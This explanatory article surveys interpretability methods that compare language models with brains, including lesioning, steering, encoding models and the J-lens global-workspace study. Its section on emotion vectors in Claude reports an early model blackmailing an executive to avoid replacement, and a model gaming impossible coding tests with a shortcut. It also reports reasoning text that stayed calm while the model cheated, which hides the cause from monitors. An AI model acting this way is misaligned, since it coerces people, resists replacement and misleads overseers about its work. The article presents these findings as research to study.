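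Another answer is to use methods with different weaknesses. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) combined lesions with stimulation. It trained a classifier to recognize several types of aphasia in transcripts of patients and healthy speakers, and to distinguish them from ordinary machine gibberish. For lesions, it ranked a model's attention heads by the effect of silencing each one, silenced more and more of them until the classifier detected the intended type of aphasia, and then restored every head it could without losing the effect. This worked in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia, and human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the answers. For stimulation, it calculated the average difference between a model's internal states when the model read patients' transcripts and when it read healthy speakers' transcripts, and added this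 difference to the internal states of an intact model.

Both methods could produce speech like that of Broca's aphasia, which is fragmented, or Wernicke's aphasia, which is fluent but makes little sense. But the sets of heads for the different types overlapped considerably, so the results don't suggest that each type corresponds to a separate part of the model. In another study, probably *Artificial Aphasias*, Roll and colleagues concluded that the errors of damaged models don't genuinely resemble human aphasia.

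The agreement between the two methods is also less independent than it appears, because the same classifier was used to choose which heads to silence and which layer and strength of stimulation to use. A fairer test is whether the effects carry over to tasks that were not used to make these choices. The effects of stimulation carried over much more reliably than those of the lesions.

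## Comparing networks with brains: text models that predict auditory cortex

Researchers can compare the errors of damaged models with those of patients, and they can also compare an intact model's internal activity with brain recordings from people who read or hear the same words. In The Transmitter in June 2026, Mariya Toneva of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems described a puzzling result from these comparisons. Language models that have only processed written text can predict activity in the auditory cortex, which processes the sounds of speech.

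Toneva's group had studied the puzzle in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (Oota, Çelik and colleagues, 2023), using functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The recordings came from six people who had listened to and read 11 stories from The Moth Radio Hour. When they read, each word stayed on the screen for as long as it lasted in the audio. The scanner took an image about every two seconds, or every six words. The group compared these images with activations from three text models (BERT, GPT-2 and FLAN-T5) and two speech models, which process sound (Wav2Vec2.0 and Whisper).

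### Predicting a scan from activations

An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain activity from a description of the stimulus. Here the description is the network's activations x₁, x₂ and so on. An MRI image consists of small blocks called voxels, and each voxel gets its own regression:

predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Ridge regression chooses the weights w that make this total as small as possible:

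sum of squared errors + λ(w₁² + w₂² + …).

The second term keeps the weights small. Oota and colleagues needed it because their regression had more weights than training scans. They used 768 activations for each scan, each at six time delays because blood flow lags behind neural activity. That makes 4,608 weights per voxel, with only 3,737 scans for training. Without the penalty, such a regression can fit the training scans perfectly, including the noise.

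A made-up example with one activation shows the steps. All values are relative to the training average.

| | Activation | Recorded response | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four training scans | −2, −1, 1, 2 | −3, −1, 2, 2 | |
| Four held-out scans | −1, 0, 1, 2 | −2, 1, 0, 3 | −1, 0, 1, 2 |

With a single activation, the best weight is the sum of activation × response over the training scans, divided by the sum of the squared activations plus λ. This gives 13/(10 + λ), which is 1 if λ is 3. The predictions for the held-out scans therefore equal the activations, and their correlation with the recorded responses is 0.87.

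Oota and colleagues held out one story of about ten minutes for testing. They divided the model's correlation for each voxel by how accurately the other participants' recordings predicted that voxel. If the model reaches 0.2 and the other participants' recordings reach 0.4, the normalized score is 0.5. The text models scored very high on this measure in the auditory cortex while people listened.

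### Letters stand in for sounds

Words with more letters usually have more sounds, and two seconds of fast speech contain more letters and sounds than two seconds of slow speech. A text model's activations carry information about the number of letters, and the auditory cortex responds to the sounds. The regression can therefore predict the auditory cortex's responses from the model's activations, even though the model has no information about sound.

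To test this explanation, Oota and colleagues removed the letter count from the activations and fitted the encoding models again:

new activation = old activation − the part predicted from the number of letters.

If an activation tends to rise by 0.1 per letter, they subtract 3 from it for a scan that covers 30 letters. This removes only linear relationships, but the encoding model is also linear and couldn't have used any others.

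Toneva writes that when her group removed the model's information about word length, its ability to predict the auditory cortex "immediately vanished". But in the published results, removing the number of letters lowered the score by more than 30%, and removing the number of words lowered it by more than 25%. We can't add these figures, because scans with more words also have more letters. Oota and colleagues still attribute the match "almost exclusively" to low-level features of the text, which also include variation in word length. The confound is well supported, but letter count alone probably doesn't account for the whole prediction.

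The text models did much better in the brain's language regions, where they kept most of their score without the low-level features. For BERT during reading, removing the letter count cut the score by 80–100% in early visual areas but by at most 20% in language regions. The speech models still predicted the auditory cortex well without the low-level features, but fell to chance in the language regions. Earlier studies had taken high scores in those regions as a sign that speech models resemble the brain's language system.

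*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) predicted brain activity from attributions, which measure how much each input word influences a model's output. These predictions were also best in the primary auditory cortex, and they improved on a baseline of acoustic features, so the letter count may not explain every match between a text model and the auditory cortex.

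Toneva says her group caught the confound only because scientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. A researcher studying a less familiar region might have taken the same score as evidence that the model and the brain work alike.

### Comparing similarities instead

Representational similarity analysis compares two systems without regression. The researcher makes a dissimilarity matrix for each system, which lists how differently the system responds to each pair of stimuli, and checks whether the two matrices match.

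Suppose a network has one unit whose activation equals the number of letters in a word, and a brain area's response equals the number of sounds. The two numbers are the same for "sun" (three), "lamp" (four) and "basket" (six), but "though" has six letters and only two sounds. Each column below lists the entries of one matrix.

| Pair | Network (letters) | Brain area (sounds) |
|---|---|---|
| sun, lamp | 1 | 1 |
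| sun, basket | 3 | 3 |
| lamp, basket | 2 | 2 |
| sun, though | 3 | 1 |
| lamp, though | 2 | 2 |
| basket, though | 0 | 4 |

For the first three words, the two matrices have a correlation of 1, although one system counts letters and the other counts sounds. Adding "though" lowers the correlation to −0.41. So this method has the same weakness as an encoding model, which researchers can expose by choosing stimuli that separate the two explanations. With real recordings, they usually compare whole patterns of activity, for instance by taking 1 minus the correlation between the patterns for two words.

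### Probes and pattern analysis

A probe does the reverse of an encoding model, predicting a property of the stimulus from the activity. Pattern analysis in brain imaging does this with voxels. A classifier gives each voxel a weight, adds up the weighted responses and uses the total to predict, for example, whether a person saw a face or a house. A linear probe does the same with a network's units.

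Oota and colleagues also used probes. The early layers of the text models predicted the low-level textual features accurately, but the models could not predict the low-level speech features at all. This supports the explanation based on letters.

*Probing artificial neural networks* distinguishes what encoding and decoding models can show. Suppose one voxel's response is 3s + g and another's is 3s − g, where s describes the sound of a word and g its grammar, and s and g are independent with equal variance. Half the difference between the voxels gives g, and a sixth of their sum gives s, so a decoder recovers both perfectly. An encoding model would show that sound accounts for 90% of the variance in each voxel and grammar for only 10%. A researcher who used only the decoder might conclude that the region represented grammar as strongly as sound.

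Decoders can also be too powerful. A flexible enough program could recognize objects from the activity of the retina, even though the retina itself doesn't recognize them. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina." Flexible probes for networks can even memorize random labels. Many researchers therefore use only linear decoders, although the next stage of a brain or network may be able to read information nonlinearly.

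### Other ways to get a high score

Correlates other than word length can also mislead. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) re-examined an influential 2021 study that scored 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. The language model GPT2-XL scored highest, and on one dataset it accounted for all the variance that could be explained given the noise in the recordings. The 2021 researchers took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT-2, may be optimized to predict the next word.

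The dataset behind that result came from people who read passages of three or four sentences, with one scan per sentence. Scans from the same passage resemble each other because the signal changes slowly. The 2021 study assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence often had its neighbours in the training set. Feghhi and colleagues built features that contained no language and only indicated which scans were close together in the same passage. These features outscored GPT2-XL in both of the dataset's experiments and accounted for 82% and 63% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained.

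They then kept each passage entirely in either the training or the test set. They scored the models by R²:

R² = 1 − (model's mean squared error / mean squared error from always predicting the training average).

In the example with four held-out scans, this is 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71. GPT2-XL reached only about 0.03 and 0.04, and sentence length, sentence position and the meanings of words out of context accounted for 81% and 90% of what it explained. An untrained GPT2-XL, with random weights, also predicts brain activity. Sentence length and position accounted for practically all of this predictive ability, which some researchers had credited to the transformer design.

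A signed June 2025 review in *Open reviews* describes the random assignment as a mistake in one particular line of papers. Oota and colleagues held out a whole story, so their study avoids this problem. Feghhi and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't analyse datasets with many hours of recordings per person, where complex features may add much more.

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set a much stricter standard. To count as aligned, a model had to predict brain activity better than controls such as time-shifted features, reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains, depend on a specific mechanism for its predictions, and come close to the reliability of the recordings. None of the 146 final comparisons passed. To check that success was possible, Jia ran some of the same tests with one brain recording in place of the model. Repeated recordings passed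 the similarity test in one dataset, but recordings from different people failed it in another, so a model's failure on that test in the second dataset is only weak evidence against alignment.

*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) found that the order of a model's layers follows the timing of the brain's response to a word, whether or not the word is predictable. Sentence length can't readily explain this match. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, confirmed earlier correlations between models and brains using other measures of similarity and fewer dimensions.

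But a reliable similarity can have several causes. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that models predicted brain activity in Mandarin, English and French. The accuracy of these predictions did not follow the same pattern as either the predictability of words or the compression of information across layers. The match may come mainly from word meanings, which a model and a brain could represent similarly while computing with them differently.

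### What a leaderboard rewards

Brain-Score.org, which researchers set up in 2018, ranks models by how closely they match the brain. The Transmitter reports that the site has ranked more than 200 vision models and now covers language models too. Researchers used to propose and defend one model, but now they can compare a dozen in one paper. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte of Columbia University calls this "a powerful framework for adjudicating among models". The rankings also depend on whether models make the same errors as people and whether their reaction times vary in the same way, so a model that scores well on brain activity can still do poorly on these other measures.

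Researchers had good reason to take such scores seriously. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes an early result from a network trained to classify images, not to resemble a brain. Its middle layers best predicted an intermediate area of the visual cortex, and its top layers best predicted a later area.

However, a leaderboard ranks models by how well they predict, whether or not they explain anything. If an auditory area responded only to the number of sounds in a word, and that number had a correlation of 0.9 with the number of letters, a letter counter would score 0.9. A crude model of hearing that estimates the number of sounds with some error might score 0.8. The letter counter would rank higher even though it has nothing to do with hearing.

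A single score also doesn't show what produced it, so *Back to the Feature* examines which dimensions of a model's activations contribute to the match. Even a perfect prediction might leave scientists with two systems they don't understand, as *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* warns about models of the retina.

Better stimuli could make rankings more informative. Eghbal Hosseini and Evelina Fedorenko looked for sentences that different language models represented differently. According to The Transmitter, none of the models matched human responses to those sentences, but they did match human responses to sentences on which the models agreed. An average over ordinary sentences could easily hide this failure.

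### Tuning models on brain data

Toneva, like Fedorenko, proposes treating language models as model organisms. Once researchers know what a model computes, they can alter the model to see which parts matter for its match to the brain. If the match is poor, they can improve it by "brain-tuning", which means training the model on brain recordings.

An encoding model fits only the weights that link a network to the brain, while brain-tuning also changes the network itself. In *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025), a speech model receives a stretch of audio, and an added layer converts the model's average output into a predicted brain response. Training adjusts both the added layer and the model's transformer layers to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and recorded responses. The researchers train a separate model for each participant.

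In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024), two of three families of speech models became better at predicting new recordings from language regions after training on brain recordings. In all three, low-level speech features contributed less to the match. The second result is more informative, because the original models had relied on those features to predict language regions, whereas we would expect training on brain data to improve predictions. Toneva adds that tuned models can predict responses from new people to new stories. But a match that results from training on brain data is not independent evidence that brains and networks arrive at similar solutions.

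### Taking mechanisms from networks to brains

Researchers can also look for particular algorithms that networks and brains share. *Explaining Brain Computation Through Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* proposes doing this both by finding a mechanism in a network and looking for it in the brain, and by starting from a match between the two and looking for the parts of the network that produce it.

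*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) first examines how a network represents the sounds in a word. "Cat" and "tack" contain the same three sounds, so a listener has to represent their order as well as their identity. The network represents each sound as a vector whose direction indicates which sound it is. The vector gets shorter and rotates as the sound comes later in the word, tracing a spiral.

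The researchers then examined recordings from electrodes in the superior temporal gyrus, a part of the human auditory cortex. The neural vectors also got shorter at later positions, with a rank correlation of −0.38. Predictability did not account for this decline, although later sounds are usually easier to predict and predictable sounds produce weaker responses.

A decline alone is modest evidence for a shared mechanism, since neurons might simply respond less as a word continues. The rotation is a more distinctive prediction, which the researchers leave to future electrode experiments.

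## Stimulating internal states: emotion concepts in Claude

Stimulating a network's internal activity can directly test what that activity does. Finding that the activity resembles a brain's, or accompanies some behaviour, doesn't show this. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for internal representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then strengthened or weakened them.

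One reason to expect such representations is that a model learns to predict text that people wrote, and an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one. Later training teaches the model to play an assistant, but developers can't specify how the assistant should behave in every situation. Anthropic suggests that the model may fill the gaps with patterns of human behaviour from its earlier training, including emotional ones.

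### From stories to a vector

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and asked Claude to write short stories in which characters experience each one. They then ran the stories through the model, recorded its activations and identified the pattern characteristic of each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

The simplest way to get such a vector is to average the activations over the stories for one emotion and subtract the average over all the stories. This removes what the stories have in common, such as grammar or narrative style. Suppose a layer has two units, with average activations of (5, 5) for the desperate stories and (2, 1) for all the stories. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by this length gives the vector v = (0.6, 0.8).

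An experimenter reads the strength of the emotion at each token as in the earlier "French" example. If the state is (1, 2), the reading is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. To stimulate the emotion, the experimenter changes the state:

h′ = h + αv.

Here h is the model's state at one layer and token, v is the emotion vector, α is the strength of the push, and h′ is the state that later layers receive. With α = 2, the state (1, 2) becomes (2.2, 3.6) and the reading rises to 4.2. With α = −2, the state becomes (−0.2, 0.4) and the reading falls to 0.2. Because v has a length of 1, the reading changes by α. Adding a multiple of a vector to the state in this way is called steering, and experiments that inject or swap concepts in Claude's "workspace" make similar changes.

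The vectors were most active on passages that clearly involved the corresponding emotion, but emotional vocabulary alone could have produced that result. The researchers therefore used prompts that differed only in a number. In one, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. Since only the number changed, the vectors must respond to more than emotional vocabulary.

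*Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (Shou and Guan, 2026) used a stricter design, controlling the texts from the start, to study jealousy of a more successful person in eight open models. Shou and Guan had another model write 200 pairs of short scenarios for jealousy and 200 for each of two factors that psychologists think produce it: the other person's superiority, and how much the domain matters to one's self-image. The scenarios in each pair were meant to differ only in the factor under study. Shou and Guan then removed the overlap between the vectors for the two factors to test each separately. Steering with these vectors raised or lowered the models' judgments of jealousy. This is evidence that the models represent jealousy, but because the judgments were about people in scenarios, it is not evidence that the models themselves are jealous.

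### Blackmail and cheating

Anthropic measured how its vectors affected Claude's choices as well as descriptions of emotion. It offered Claude pairs of activities from a set of 64, some appealing and some repugnant, such as helping to defraud elderly people. Claude tended to prefer activities that activated the vectors for pleasant emotions. Adding one of these vectors while Claude read an option also made it more likely to choose that option.

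In the blackmail test, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, so steering could raise or lower the rate. The released model rarely resorts to blackmail.

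The researchers also gave the model programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one task, the model had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the test cases shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but didn't solve the general problem. The reading for "desperate" rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the shortcut passed.

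| Change to the model's activations | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|
| More "desperate" | More blackmail and more cheating |
| More "calm" | Less blackmail and less cheating |
| Less "calm" | More cheating, often with emotional outbursts |
| Moderately more "anger" | More blackmail |
| Much more "anger" | The model revealed the affair to the whole company |
| Less "nervous" | More blackmail |

The effects of "desperate" and "calm" are the strongest evidence because they appear in two different kinds of test. However, the researchers chose "desperate" from 171 vectors because of its interesting activity in the blackmail scenario. Tests in new scenarios would show whether the weaker findings, such as the effect of "nervous", hold up.

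It is also uncertain how specific the effects are. Similar emotions have similar vectors, so steering with one also raises the readings of the others. If the vectors for "desperate" and "panicked" both have a length of 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, adding 2 times the first raises the reading of the second by 1.6. To show that desperation itself matters, an experimenter would have to remove the part the vectors share and steer with the rest, as Shou and Guan did for their two factors.

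Reducing the "calm" vector raised the rate of cheating and produced capital letters and remarks such as "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" Increasing the "desperate" vector raised the rate just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so someone monitoring only the text would have missed the cause. Anthropic therefore proposes monitoring the vectors for early signs of misbehaviour. It also warns that training a model to suppress emotional language might teach it to mask the representations instead of removing them.

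### Whose emotion, and for how long?

A monitor would have to allow for high readings that don't concern the assistant. In the blackmail test, "desperate" first became active when the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep the affair quiet. It became active again when the model wrote its own response as Alex, and spiked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained. The reading returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails.

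The researchers conclude that the representations are mainly local. They track the emotion most relevant to what the model is processing or about to write, not how Claude "feels" over time. While Claude writes a story, for instance, they track the character's emotions, and they may return to the assistant's when the story ends.

So the study found no lasting mood, meaning a state that persists across unrelated topics. One could still exist, since a model could store an emotion in a form that vectors derived from stories would miss. The model could also behave consistently without storing an emotion, because attention lets it use the emails to recompute the relevant emotion at every new token.

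Anthropic writes that none of these results show whether the model has subjective experiences. It uses the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble human emotions and depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. It defends calling the model "desperate" by arguing that the word refers to a measurable pattern with demonstrable effects. The label is reasonable shorthand, but it comes from the word the researchers used to request the stories. Readers may assume that the pattern has other properties of human desperation that the experiments did not test.

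### When is a machine in a state?

The same uncertainty affects studies that call language models anxious, depressed or addicted. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, count any change in how a machine responds as a state, so a steered Claude is in a state by their definition. They argue that whether we can learn about a particular human process from such a state depends partly on how the state came about.

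| Route | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The input names or depicts the state | A model reads a story about trauma |
| Consequences | The state follows from the outcomes of the machine's own actions | An agent's actions stop affecting its rewards |
| Perturbation | An experimenter changes the weights or activations | Researchers steer Claude towards "desperate" |

How people learn a fear can matter even when their responses look the same. In a 2004 experiment, Olsson and Phelps taught people to fear a face by giving them shocks, by letting them watch someone else receive shocks, or by telling them that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it. When it appeared too briefly for them to consciously perceive, the people who had only been told about the shock no longer reacted.

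Describing an emotional situation to a language model is a weak way to stimulate an internal state, because the model's training text already contains the expected response. In 2025 Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a clinical anxiety questionnaire. It scored in the low range at first, in the high range after reading about a traumatic event, and in between when it then read a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber showed the same texts to three models from other developers and asked what a person would score after reading them. The three models predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4 may therefore have continued the text in a predictable way, without anything like anxiety. The predictions don't prove that it did, because a model with a process like anxiety would give the same answers.

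Steering avoids this problem because the steered and unsteered models receive the same input, so the input can't explain the difference between them. But an emotion vector is still derived from descriptions, in this case stories, and it may represent a character that the model learned from text.

Schulz and Scheuber propose three criteria for claiming that a machine's state corresponds to a human process. The first, the cause criterion, requires a study to compare the machine with an identical, untreated copy, establish whether an ability or only a choice has changed, and record how long the change lasts. The Claude study does well on this criterion. The unsteered model is an exact copy, and the researchers measured actions instead of questionnaire answers. Steering does not change the weights, so after it stops, its effects can persist only through the text already written. The researchers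 would still need to show that the steered model kept its other abilities.

The alternatives criterion requires a study to exclude explanations that involve no process shared with people. Two such explanations are that the treatment damaged the model in general and that a learned character produces the behaviour. An experimenter can test the second by telling an unsteered copy to act desperate. If that copy blackmails as often as the steered model, the vector may only evoke the character. That result would fit Anthropic's explanation that Claude plays a character with human-like reactions, but it would weaken any claim that the model shares a process with desperate people.

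Under the correspondence criterion, the results have to fit one theory of the human process better than its rivals. Schulz and Scheuber take their example from learned helplessness, in which animals exposed to shocks they can't control later fail to escape shocks even when they can. For decades researchers thought the animals had learned that their actions were useless. The rival theory was that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and that animals with control learn to suppress it. Both theories predicted the same behaviour. In 2005 Amat and colleagues tested the two theories by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats turned a wheel to stop the shocks. The rats still learned to stop the shocks, but a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control. This supported the theory that passivity is the default.

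Nobody has run a comparable test on Claude, for instance one that compares two competing theories of how desperation changes human decisions. We can claim that a "desperate" pattern increases blackmail without such a test, but we would need one to conclude anything about people. Luo Lab at Stanford also considers it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains, though it does see a use for a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention in language models.

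Schulz and Scheuber applied the criteria to 43 published studies and found none that met all three. Eleven fully met the cause criterion, and only three compared rival theories, all inconclusively. Two language models coded the studies, and no person has checked their work, so the exact counts are provisional. The most promising design in the set comes from Schulz's own preprint, which induces a state through the consequences of a model's actions. It used 16 pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. In every pair, that copy later learned a new task faster. Schulz has not yet tested whether merely describing the two histories to an untrained copy would produce the same difference.

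### Pushes outside the normal range

A large push can put a network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use, as can setting a unit to zero. Suppose the reading for "desperate" in the two-unit example normally lies between 0 and 5. A push of 10 would raise it from 2.2 to 12.2. Training has not prepared the later layers for such an input, so the resulting behaviour may be weak evidence of what the model does at a reading of 4.

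Even moderate steering can create an unnatural combination of activations. When a model processes text about a desperate person, many other activations change along with the emotion vector, but steering changes only the vector.

The results for "anger" illustrate the difficulty. A very angry person might well expose an affair without thinking of the advantage of keeping it secret, so the model's behaviour under strong stimulation makes psychological sense. But the stimulation may also have disrupted the model's ability to plan, and the change in behaviour is compatible with both explanations.

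To guard against this, experimenters can record the range of readings on ordinary text and stay within it. They can also check whether the effect grows gradually from small pushes, and Anthropic did measure cheating at a range of strengths. As in lesion studies, experimenters can also test unrelated abilities and compare the effect with that of random vectors of the same length.

As a placebo, Shou and Guan built a vector for whether a scenario took place on a Tuesday or a Thursday, which should have no bearing on jealousy. If this "weekday" vector had the same effect as the others, the method would be picking up something other than the psychology of jealousy. In Claude, the opposite effects of "desperate" and "calm" offer some similar reassurance, because they show that the result depends on the direction of the push as well as its size.

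### Pathways the model does not normally use

Even a small push along a direction can change the model's behaviour as predicted, but through a pathway that plays no part when the model works normally. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda called this an interpretability illusion in 2023.

Suppose a layer has two units. The first has an activation of 1 for desperate texts and −1 for calm ones, but no later part of the network uses it. The second would trigger blackmail if it became active, but it stays at 0 on every ordinary text, so the model never blackmails anyone, however desperate the text.

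An experimenter now searches for a direction that distinguishes the two kinds of text and also controls blackmail, and finds d = (0.8, 0.6). The reading is 0.8 for the desperate state (1, 0) and −0.8 for the calm state (−1, 0), so d looks like a representation of desperation. To test it, the experimenter gives the calm state the reading of the desperate one:

new state = old state + (desired reading − old reading) × d.

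The difference between the readings is 1.6, so the experimenter adds (1.28, 0.96) and gets (0.28, 0.96). The second unit has risen from 0 to 0.96, and the model resorts to blackmail. The change in the second unit caused the blackmail, but the difference between the texts came from the first unit, and only the experimenter's choice of direction connected the two. The experimenter would naturally conclude, wrongly, that desperation causes blackmail in this model.

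Three further interventions show what goes wrong:

- Replace the whole calm state with the desperate one. The result is (1, 0), the second unit stays at 0, and nothing happens. If changing one direction does more than replacing the entire state, the experimenter should suspect an illusion.
- Transfer the value of each unit separately. Neither transfer has any effect, so the result depends on mixing the two.
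- Remove d from the desperate state. This gives (0.36, −0.48), which again moves the second unit to a value that it never has normally. Lesioning a direction can therefore create the same illusion as stimulating it.

Random directions are a poor control here, because the experimenter chose d for its effect on behaviour and would expect it to outperform them.

The illusion is most likely when researchers search for whichever direction has the largest effect. It is less likely with a vector calculated from averages. In the example, the average desperate state minus the average calm state is (2, 0), so adding this vector doesn't change the second unit. But the Claude researchers derived their vectors from stories and used them in email and programming tasks. A unit whose activity differs between desperate and calm stories might normally be inactive in the email task, but if steering activated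 it, it could still affect whether Claude chooses blackmail.

The natural rise of the "desperate" reading before blackmail doesn't show that what it measures influences the decision, since the unconnected unit in the example also tracks desperation perfectly. A better test would copy the complete state at one layer from an unsteered run with a high reading into an unsteered run of the same scenario with a low reading. If blackmail becomes more likely, that layer carries something that affects the decision. The experimenter could then check whether the later components that steering activates are also active when the unsteered model decides to blackmail.

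## Testing a theory of the brain: the global workspace in Claude

The emotion study looked inside Claude for each emotion on a list. Another group at Anthropic started from a theory of the human brain and tested whether Claude is organized the way the theory describes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small part of Claude's internal activity has much the same role as the information that people are conscious of.

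### The theory and its five predictions

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, starts from the observation that most of what the brain does is unconscious. Specialized systems for vision, language and movement work quickly, in parallel and largely in isolation. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when the brain selects it and broadcasts it to all of these systems. A driver who consciously sees a red light can therefore brake, mention the light to a passenger, or later use it to explain being late.

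The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, with Jean-Pierre Changeux, proposed that neurons do this through cells with long connections, which amplify one representation and share it across the cortex. They expect two signs of this process. The first is ignition. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus, the activity it caused either dies away or suddenly spreads and sustains itself. The second is limited capacity, which is why people concentrating on one thing can fail to notice a person in a gorilla costume.

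The theory explains access, meaning that information is available for speech, reasoning and the control of action. Felt experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, may or may not be the same thing as access. Gurnee and colleagues tested only for access and take no position on whether Claude feels anything.

They looked for representations with five properties that neuroscientists associate with conscious access.

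| Property | What it means in a language model |
|---|---|
| Report | The model can name the concept when asked |
| Deliberate control | An instruction can activate the concept or keep it inactive |
| Internal reasoning | The concept serves as an unspoken step towards an answer |
| Flexible use | Many different operations can use the same representation |
| Selectivity | Routine processing does not depend on it |

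### The Jacobian lens

The researchers started with the first property by looking for directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to output a particular word, immediately or later.

Suppose an experimenter slightly changes the state h at layer l. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final state, from which the model chooses its next token. A matrix of derivatives, known as a Jacobian, describes this effect. Each entry is the amount by which one number in the final state changes per unit of change in one number at layer l. The researchers calculated the matrix for many positions in 1,000 prompts, including the effects on later positions, and averaged the results for each layer:

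J_l = average of (∂ final state / ∂ state at layer l).

To read a state, they multiply it by this average and then apply the model's own last steps:

token scores = W × normalize(J_l × h_l).

Normalization rescales the numbers. W, the unembedding matrix, has one row for each token in the vocabulary and gives each token a score. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, sorts these scores to produce a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model output.

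A small example shows why the average matters. Suppose a state h has two numbers, the first of which is 1 whenever the text is about a spider, and here h = (1, 0). The vocabulary has three tokens, with rows (1, 0) for "spider", (0, 1) for "eight" and (0, −1) for "six". In one prompt, which asks how many legs the animal has, the later layers use the first number to support "eight". In three other prompts, they use it to mention the animal. The table leaves out normalization, which would not change the order of the scores here.

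| Prompt | Rows of the Jacobian | J × h | "spider" | "eight" | "six" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about legs | (0, 0), (2, 1) | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Each of the other three | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all four | (1.5, 0), (0.5, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A lens based only on the question about legs would label this state "eight", because the model uses the state to reach that answer. The averaged lens labels it "spider", because the state generally makes the model more likely to say that word.

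Multiplying W by J_l gives one direction for each token, its J-lens vector. In the example, these are (1.5, 0) for "spider", (0.5, 1) for "eight" and (−0.5, −1) for "six". The J-space is the set of states that are sums of positive multiples of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. If the limit in the example is one vector, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. The state (1, 0) lies on the "spider" ray, while (0, 1) lies on none of them. Because the J-space is a set of states rather than a group of neurons, any unit can contribute to states both inside and outside it. The J-space part of a state is the nearest point in the J-space, and in Claude it accounts for at most 10% of the variance in a layer's activations.

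Older lenses work less well for this purpose. The logit lens applies W directly to a middle layer, and in earlier layers it often produces meaningless fragments. The tuned lens uses a map that researchers train to predict the model's output, and it tends to show the answer without the intermediate steps. For one question whose answer was "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from an early layer onwards, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The J-lens predicts the next token least accurately of the three, but removing its directions disturbed the model's answers to such questions about twice as much. The rankings of brain models also showed that the most accurate predictor isn't always the best guide to the mechanism.

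The J-lens can name only concepts that have a single token. "Blackmail", for instance, appears only as "black". The lens also gives an unstructured list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may appear together with no indication of how they are related.

### Five tests

In most of the experiments, the researchers swapped two concepts and left everything else in the state unchanged. For example, the state

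2 × spider + 0.5 × ant + the rest

becomes

0.5 × spider + 2 × ant + the rest.

The researchers first tested verbal report by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared strongly in the lens just before Claude answered "Soccer". When they swapped soccer for rugby, it answered "Rugby". The method partly guarantees this result, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words. For a harder test, they used concept vectors derived without the lens, from Claude's activity when asked about each concept. They split each vector into its J-space part, which had only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder, and scaled both to the same size. Swapping the J-space parts put the new word among the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders.

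To test deliberate control, researchers told Claude to evaluate 3² − 2 while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", though neither number appeared in the text. Without such instructions, the target concepts almost never appeared in the lens. However, mentioning a concept activated it nearly as often as telling Claude to concentrate on it, so priming accounts for much of this effect. Prompts that called the concept irrelevant are better evidence of control, because they kept its activation well below the level produced by a mere mention. Telling Claude not to think about the concept did little to suppress it, much as people who try not to think of a white bear end up thinking of one.

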